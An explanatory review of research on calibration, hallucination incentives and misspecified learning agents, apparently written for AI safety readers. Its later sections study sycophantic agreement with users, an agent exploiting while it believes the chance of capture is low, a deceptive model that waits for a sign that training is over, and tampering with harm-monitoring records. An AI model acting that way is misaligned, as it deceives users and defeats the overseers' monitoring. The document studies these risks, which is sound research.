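In this theorem, calibration means matching the distribution of the training text. A model that declines to answer more often than the writers of that text did is less calibrated in this sense, though it makes fewer false statements. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a well-aligned model *should* be poorly calibrated by this standard. That conclusion does not justify the overconfidence on multiple-choice questions, where calibration means that the model's confidence matches how often its answers are right.

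### Why right-or-wrong grading pays for guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and "I don't know" earns 0. An answer with a chance p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero when

p > L/(1 + L)

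If wrong answers lose no points, any answer with some chance of being right beats abstaining. With a penalty of 1 point, answering is better only if the chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 points and 90% with a penalty of 9. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit at most. Developers choose data and training methods partly by these scores, so a method that reduces false answers can appear to make a model worse.

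Their 2026 paper demonstrates this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The researchers had a model answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This reduced the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, but raised its average score from 0.43 to 0.52 when 1 point was deducted for each error. The method also lowered accuracy and raised the penalised score for the other three models they tested, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

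They propose that tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust how often it abstains. The four models did abstain more when the stated penalty was higher, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. With a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%, but fewer than 75% of each model's answers were right.

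The argument has some gaps. *Paper close reading*, an essay on the 2025 paper's abstract and introduction, notes that hallucination rates have fallen in leading models even as their benchmark scores have climbed. If developers optimised only for accuracy, guessing should have persisted. Developers probably also care about errors, in which case benchmark grading is only one of several pressures. The essay also points out that graders sometimes fail to recognise plausible falsehoods and reward them, which a penalty for wrong answers would not prevent.

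*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues' analysis doesn't empirically separate a model's inability to retrieve a fact from its incentive to guess. The guessing argument also only partly explains overconfidence, because right-or-wrong grading neither rewards nor penalises accurate confidence. A model can give its best guess, add that it is only 10% confident, and still get full credit if the guess is right.

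### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

One remedy is to reward accurate confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to reason, answer and then state a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating confidence p, which gives p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

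Log loss is also proper, but it would work less well here because the expected reward for an honest answer, p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), is negative unless p is above about 0.65. On harder questions, a model could do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, for a reward of exactly 0. In a toy task with five uncertain outcomes, Damani and colleagues found that the model trained with log loss learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so it had perfect calibration and no accuracy. This did not happen on real questions, where the log-loss version was only slightly worse than the Brier version.

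Their main experiment started from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six sets of questions not used in training, on trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar calibration error |
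|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Half credit for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54% | 0.35 |
| Right-or-wrong reward plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Calibration error fell on HotpotQA even with the right-or-wrong reward, because the base model's stated confidence was already much too high and training improved its accuracy. After this training, the model stated confidences of 0.9 to 1 for nearly every answer. A model that always claimed certainty would have a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, and this model's calibration errors of 0.37 and 0.46 match its shares of wrong answers almost exactly.

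The Brier term nearly removed the calibration error on the training task, with little loss of accuracy. Most of the benefit came from the reward, not from the extra reasoning about uncertainty. Prompting the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

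The results were weaker on unfamiliar tasks, where the error was still large at 0.21 and the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often summed to more than 1. On HotpotQA, the sums were close to 1. The proper score had improved both coherence and calibration, but mainly on the kind of question used in training. Averages can also mislead. The right-or-wrong model looked well calibrated on a common-sense test only because it was right about 90% of the time and always reported high confidence.

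The method also worked with other starting models. For OLMo-2-7B, the HotpotQA error was 0.09 with the Brier term and 0.38 without it. The benefit was smaller for Qwen3-8B, where the errors were 0.23 and 0.36.

Later work builds on the same reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds the confidence expressed during the reasoning to the confidence stated with the answer. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence before and after reasoning. The estimate made before reasoning is harder to train, and it can collapse to a few values when the training signal is weak.

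Other researchers reward abstention instead of stated confidence. *KARL* (2026) found that a right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention in two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. A three-way reward restored it but significantly reduced accuracy. KARL's own reward, which depends on what the model can answer, reduced false answers while maintaining accuracy. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), an expression of uncertainty received the same reward as a right answer. After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55% of questions in one factual test and 28% in a harder science test, mostly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Under that reward alone, the best policy is to abstain unless certain, so selective abstention depends on training stopping before the model reaches that policy or on something else preventing it.

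### How often leading models guess

For the newest commercial models, public figures on abstention are easier to find than calibration measurements. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests factual knowledge on more than 40 topics and lets models decline to answer. It defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all questions a model did not answer correctly.

When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. In October 2026, the firm released version 1.1, which left out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on this version, which the firm attributes to the change in questions.

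The hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, measures guessing rather than calibration. Suppose a model is 90% confident on 60 questions and 30% confident on another 40, and is right that often. If it answers everything, it gets 66 right and 34 wrong, for a hallucination rate of 100%. If it abstains on the 40 harder questions, it gets 54 right and 6 wrong, for a rate of 13%. Its probabilities are the same and perfectly calibrated in both cases, and only the threshold for answering has changed. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion weights. The most accurate model in the same results, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of questions correctly.

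### Evidence about selection by likelihood

The overconfidence of deployed models is weak evidence that selection by likelihood favours miscalibrated predictors. Base models are selected by likelihood, and their token probabilities are mostly well calibrated on ordinary questions. Calibration gets worse when developers select for something else. This fits the theory that proper losses yield calibration when the model class includes easy corrections to its members' predictions.

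But the two causes are not fully separate. Post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning, which minimises log loss on example answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis in which Zhu and others attribute much of the miscalibration to instruction tuning and synthetic data. If the examples mostly show confident, correct answers, a model can match them well and still be overconfident on questions it gets wrong. Selection by likelihood on one distribution would then lead to miscalibration on another, as with the memorising transformers. Comparing only the base model and the finished assistant cannot show how much each part of post-training contributes. Damani and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of the reward, but none of its trained versions was fine-tuned by likelihood alone.

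Base models provide more direct evidence. The percentages they stated were poorly calibrated in both sets of experiments, and Nakkiran and colleagues' theory predicts that base models lose calibration when an answer requires long reasoning. In these cases, low log loss on text did not ensure calibrated confidence in answers, which supports claim (a), that selection by likelihood does not ensure calibration. This evidence does not support claim (c), because nobody has shown that a better predictor was available but not selected.

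## Arguments about agents whose hypotheses exclude the truth

Most of the learners described so far predict data they do not influence. An agent acts on its predictions, and its actions affect both what it gains and what it sees next. Work on agents with wrong hypotheses consists mostly of theorems and small examples, with few measurements.

### Realisability

Most guarantees for Bayesian agents assume realisability, which means that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and has positive prior weight. The essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* cites a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins that, in this case, if the agent keeps to one policy, its predictions eventually match what happens under that policy. The agent can still be wrong about what other actions would have led to.

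Without realisability, predictions may never settle. Suppose a forecaster assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and considers every bias equally likely. The outcomes come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the forecaster gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that is about to stop appearing. The predicted probability of heads swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, although predicting a repeat of the last outcome would almost always be right. If heads and tails alternated, the forecaster's hypotheses would also exclude the truth, but the forecast would settle at 0.5, the overall frequency of heads.

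The essay argues that we should generally expect an agent's hypotheses to exclude the truth, because an agent cannot run an exact model of something that needs more computation than it has, and the world contains the agent's own hardware along with everything else. Two agents also cannot both hold exact models of each other. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe a version of this problem from game theory. Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may not belong to it, and if Bob adopts a strategy outside the class, Alice's assumption is false.

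A reader of the essay objected that learning doesn't always require simulation. Suppose an unknown function returns either the size of the largest fully connected group in a network or the size of the largest group with no connections between its members. Both are hard to compute in general, but one query about a fully connected network reveals which function it is. Another reader replied that such cases are contrived, and that no class of hypotheses that people can write down and learn from will contain an exact description of the universe. That reply is convincing, but it leaves open how much harm an inexact description does.

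### Actions that confirm a wrong model

One kind of harm arises because an agent's actions determine its data. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, defined a stable state for agents with wrong models. In this state, the agent's actions are optimal given its belief, and its belief is the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth on the data those actions produce. Berk's theorem describes where beliefs settle when the source of data is fixed, whereas here the source changes with the agent's behaviour.

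Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply the idea to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. In their model, a chatbot either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects the mistake, and tries to win approval. Its hypotheses have one parameter θ. Agreeing wins approval with probability θ and correcting with probability 1 − θ, so the chatbot cannot represent a user who likes both. Suppose users actually approve of 60% of agreements and 80% of corrections. The best-fitting parameter is then

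θ = 0.6 × (share of agreements) + 0.2 × (share of corrections)

| How often the chatbot agrees | Expected approval for agreeing | Expected approval for correcting | What looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 60% | 40% | Agreeing |
| 80% of the time | 52% | 48% | Agreeing |
| Half the time | 40% | 60% | Correcting |
| Never | 20% | 80% | Correcting |

A chatbot that always agrees expects 60% approval and gets it. It is perfectly calibrated on the cases it sees and wrong only about corrections, which it never makes. Trying some corrections is not enough to fix this. If it agrees 80% of the time, corrections get more approval in its own data, but no single θ fits both approval rates, and the fit depends mostly on the more common action. The best-fitting hypothesis favours correction only when the chatbot agrees less than 75% of the time.

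Xu and colleagues prove that correcting is the only behaviour that can persist if users approve of more than half of corrections and less than half of agreements. A chatbot with a correct model would need only a higher approval rate for corrections than for agreements. The threshold of one half comes from the chatbot's wrong assumption that the two rates sum to one, and a different wrong model would give different thresholds. If both rates are below half, the chatbot switches back and forth, because it infers from low approval of one action that approval of the other must be high. Their result on hallucination is the same theorem with the actions renamed as a fluent falsehood and a less fluent truth.

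In their model of deception, an agent can take a safe reward of 10 or try an exploit that yields 100 if it succeeds and -100 if the agent is caught. The exploit is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. The agent's estimate of that chance is confined to some range. If the range is 0 to 10%, the agent keeps exploiting however often it is caught, because its estimate can't rise above 10%. If the range is entirely above 45%, it never exploits. If the range extends both below and above 45%, honesty is stable, but deception remains justifiable because an honest agent never learns the real risk.

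Xu and colleagues write that it is "irrelevant" to this result whether the true risk lies within the agent's range. That is right for the third case, where the problem is missing data, but misleading for the first, because they assume a true risk above 45%, which a range of 0 to 10% excludes.

### Do the experiments test the theory?

Xu and colleagues ran both games on six models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT series. In the first game, they prompted each model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" by agreeing with or correcting the user, and showed it the results of its last ten choices. They ran each of 100 combinations of approval rates ten times, for 50 rounds per run. The models mostly corrected users in cases where, according to the theorem, correction is the only lasting behaviour. Results varied widely between runs when both rates were high, and the models switched often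 between agreeing and correcting when both were low.

This agrees with the theory, but a much simpler rule that involves no beliefs about users would produce a similar pattern. The rule is to repeat an action that won approval and switch after one that did not. It switches in 90% of rounds when both approval rates are 10%, and stays with either action for long stretches when both are 90%. When the rates are 10% for agreeing and 90% for correcting, it corrects 90% of the time. A sharper test would be to ask the models how much approval they expect from the action they have stopped taking. The theory predicts an answer of 40% after a long run of agreement at 60% approval.

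The second experiment fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because the prompts dictated the model's beliefs. One prompt told the model that it believed the risk of capture was below 10% and rarely updated this belief, even after failures. The model then chose the exploit almost every time, even when capture was certain. Another prompt told the model that the risk was above 90%, and it almost never chose the exploit, even when the risk was zero. These results show that the models follow such instructions, but not that training gives models fixed ranges of belief.

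Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should build agents that cannot form the optimistic beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. In this game, that means deliberately miscalibrating the agent. The designer must also know in advance which errors are safe.

### A bound on harm that needs the truth

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, take a different approach to safety. They propose a guardrail that blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory of the world gives it a high probability of causing harm. Their main bound covers data that need not be independent. It assumes a countable list of theories, one of which is true and has prior weight w. The argument has four steps:

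1. If the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its posterior weight does not rise on average. The chance that its posterior weight ever falls below δw is therefore at most δ.
2. At each moment, the guardrail keeps every theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it.
3. If α is less than δw, the true theory stays on this shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − δ.
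4. The highest probability of harm on the shortlist is then at least as high as the true one.

The first step requires the truth to be among the theories, and the third requires knowing roughly how much prior weight it has. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and δ is 1%, α must be below about 10⁻³². The shortlist can then include theories with almost no support, and some of them may imply that nearly any action is harmful.

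If the truth is missing, the best available theory may not stay on the shortlist either. The first step relies on the same protection against lucky rivals that the Markov bound described earlier provides, and that protection can fail in a misspecified class. In Grünwald and Langford's classification problem, the good classifier would eventually drop off the shortlist for any fixed α.

Bengio and colleagues remark that their convergence result for independent data can be adapted by replacing the true theory with the theories closest to it in KL divergence. This replacement works for finite classes but not for every countable one, as the same counterexample shows. Even where it works, the guardrail bounds the harm predicted by the best available theory, not the actual harm. A theory can fit ordinary data well and be badly wrong about rare disasters, as the normal curve is in Owhadi and colleagues'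 example.

The experiment does not address this problem, because the true hypothesis was always among the 1,024 considered. An agent chose among ten actions with unknown rewards, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. When α was near zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

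Another difficulty arises even if the truth is on the list. One theory may predict harm, while another predicts only what the monitoring system *records* as harm. The two fit equally well while the records are accurate. If the system ever fails, the data favour the second theory, even though people care about what the first one predicts. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a low enough α would keep both theories on the shortlist until such a failure, so an agent could avoid the first act of tampering if tampering is harm under the first theory.

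### Is the missing truth the main problem?

An earlier proposal, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), also relied on agreement among plausible theories. It describes a learner that imitates a human demonstrator, tracks several of the most probable models of the demonstrator, and asks the human for help when those models disagree. The inner alignment problem is that training may select a model that performs well while pursuing its own aims, and then turns harmful at a chosen moment. If the true model is always among those consulted, the learner cannot act on such a model's prediction unless the true model predicts the same action.

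In the comments, evhub, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, objected that the post ruled out the problem by assuming the trained model was a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah replied that the Bayesian updating represented the training process, which could still select a harmful model. evhub accepted this and withdrew the objection.

A more serious disagreement remained between evhub and Vanessa Kosoy. evhub argued that most of the danger lies in the difference between Bayesian inference and gradient descent. Gradient descent produces one model, roughly the most probable one under some preference for simplicity, so there are no rival models to consult. Training several networks may not help, because similarly trained networks tend to make the same mistakes.

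Kosoy replied that any effective learning algorithm must approximate Bayesian inference under some rich prior. The remaining task is to extract a measure of confidence from it, perhaps by varying the starting weights or adding noise to training. Kosoy also proposed training a predictor only on artificial environments drawn from a simplicity prior. Asking for help would earn 0, and a prediction would earn

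1 − (1 − δ) × maxᵢ (pᵢ + ε)/(qᵢ + ε)

where pᵢ is the stated probability of outcome i, qᵢ is the true one, and δ and ε are small constants. With δ = 0.1 and a negligible ε, a correct forecast earns 0.1. Saying 0.8 when the truth is 0.6 earns −0.2, so the predictor does better by asking. Kosoy said that this particular formula was probably not quite right.

evhub answered that a deceptive model could behave well until it saw a sign that training was over, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a published number too large for anyone to factor at the time. Kosoy replied that realisability rules this out. If the real world is a draw from the same prior as the training environments, no model can tell the two apart. evhub agreed that, under this definition, realisability was "where the difficulty is", and seriously doubted that the assumption would hold in practice.

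That settled the point for Kosoy's proposal, but not for Bayesian guarantees in general. Earlier results support each side. Grünwald and Langford's posterior fails under exact Bayesian updating, with no gradient descent involved. In Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment, networks could represent the correct nesting rule, but training still often selected the counting rule. Realisability is the more basic problem for proving a guarantee, because the proof has to assume it. For the networks that companies train today, evhub's point is more immediate, because a guarantee that depends on consulting rival models does not apply to a single network.

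Another commenter, paulfchristiano, raised a problem that would remain even if both gaps were closed, which is that the true model might have a much lower prior probability than the harmful ones. If describing it takes 100 bits more than describing a harmful rival, the rival is 2¹⁰⁰ times more probable under the prior, and 100 bits is a tiny difference between models a trillion bits long. michaelcohen expected the true model to be simpler, because a harmful model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. paulfchristiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of the programs it runs, for example if it searches for that program instead of storing it.

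### Hypotheses that leave things open

Kosoy proposes infra-Bayesianism for agents whose hypotheses exclude the truth. In this framework, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent picks the action whose worst expected result within the set is best.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates this with a bet. There are two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. An agent called Omega picks one and offers a bet that pays $1.10 for a right answer and costs $1 for a wrong one. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that the choice of question does not depend on his answers, expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega can predict both Bob's answers and the correct ones, and asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if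 he would be right on both, so his average result is

0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475

Bob's probabilities are calibrated over all questions but not over the ones Omega asks. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, makes no assumption about how Omega chooses questions. For any answers she might give, the possibilities she considers include a way of choosing that makes her lose on average, so she declines. Bob could also avoid losing by considering that Omega's choice might depend on his answers.

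The two-coin problem shows how such an agent learns and what it gives up by being cautious. Instead of fixing the probability of heads at 0.2 or 0.8, one hypothesis now allows any value from 0.2 to 0.45 and the other any value from 0.55 to 0.8. If the true probability is 0.6, the second hypothesis is true, even though it doesn't specify the exact value. Once the tosses have ruled out the first hypothesis, the agent knows that an even $1 bet on heads gains at least $0.10 on average. The actual average gain is $0.20, while the ordinary two-coin forecaster expects $0.60.

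The agent now chooses between the bet and a sure payment. If the payment is $0.30, the two-coin forecaster wrongly prefers the bet, while the infra-Bayesian agent takes the payment. If the payment is $0.15, the infra-Bayesian agent still takes it, although betting would gain 5 cents more. If the coin is fair, neither hypothesis is true and the guarantee no longer holds. Infra-Bayesianism therefore weakens the realisability assumption but still requires some *partial* description in the class to be true.

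Updating is also more complicated, because after an observation the worst case for the rest of a plan may differ from the worst case for the whole plan. The agent could then abandon a plan it had good reason to choose. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains how the update avoids this. Each distribution in the set carries an extra number that records the value of the possibilities the observation has ruled out. If every set contains one distribution and all the uncertainty between sets has ordinary weights, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

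Aryal and colleagues also built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It had lower worst-case regret than classical learners. Since the agent plans for the worst case, this result is better evidence that the implementation works than that planning this way is wise.

The theory has advanced further than the software. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proved that such an agent can learn in repeated choices among actions, but left open when it can do so with a reasonable amount of computation. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) also covered problems in which actions change the state of the environment.

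In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first efficient algorithm for a special case, in which each hypothesis consists of linear constraints on the average outcome of each action. In a simpler version of their method, the learner keeps a record of which average outcomes it has found to be possible. It picks the action with the best worst case under that record, repeats it many times, and widens the record if the average result falls outside it. It never needs to learn about possibilities that do not arise. With the full method, total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so average regret per round approaches zero.

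That shortfall is measured against the worst case under the true hypothesis, not the best result available in the actual environment. In the coin example, the standard would be $0.10 a toss instead of $0.20. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve them unless P = NP.
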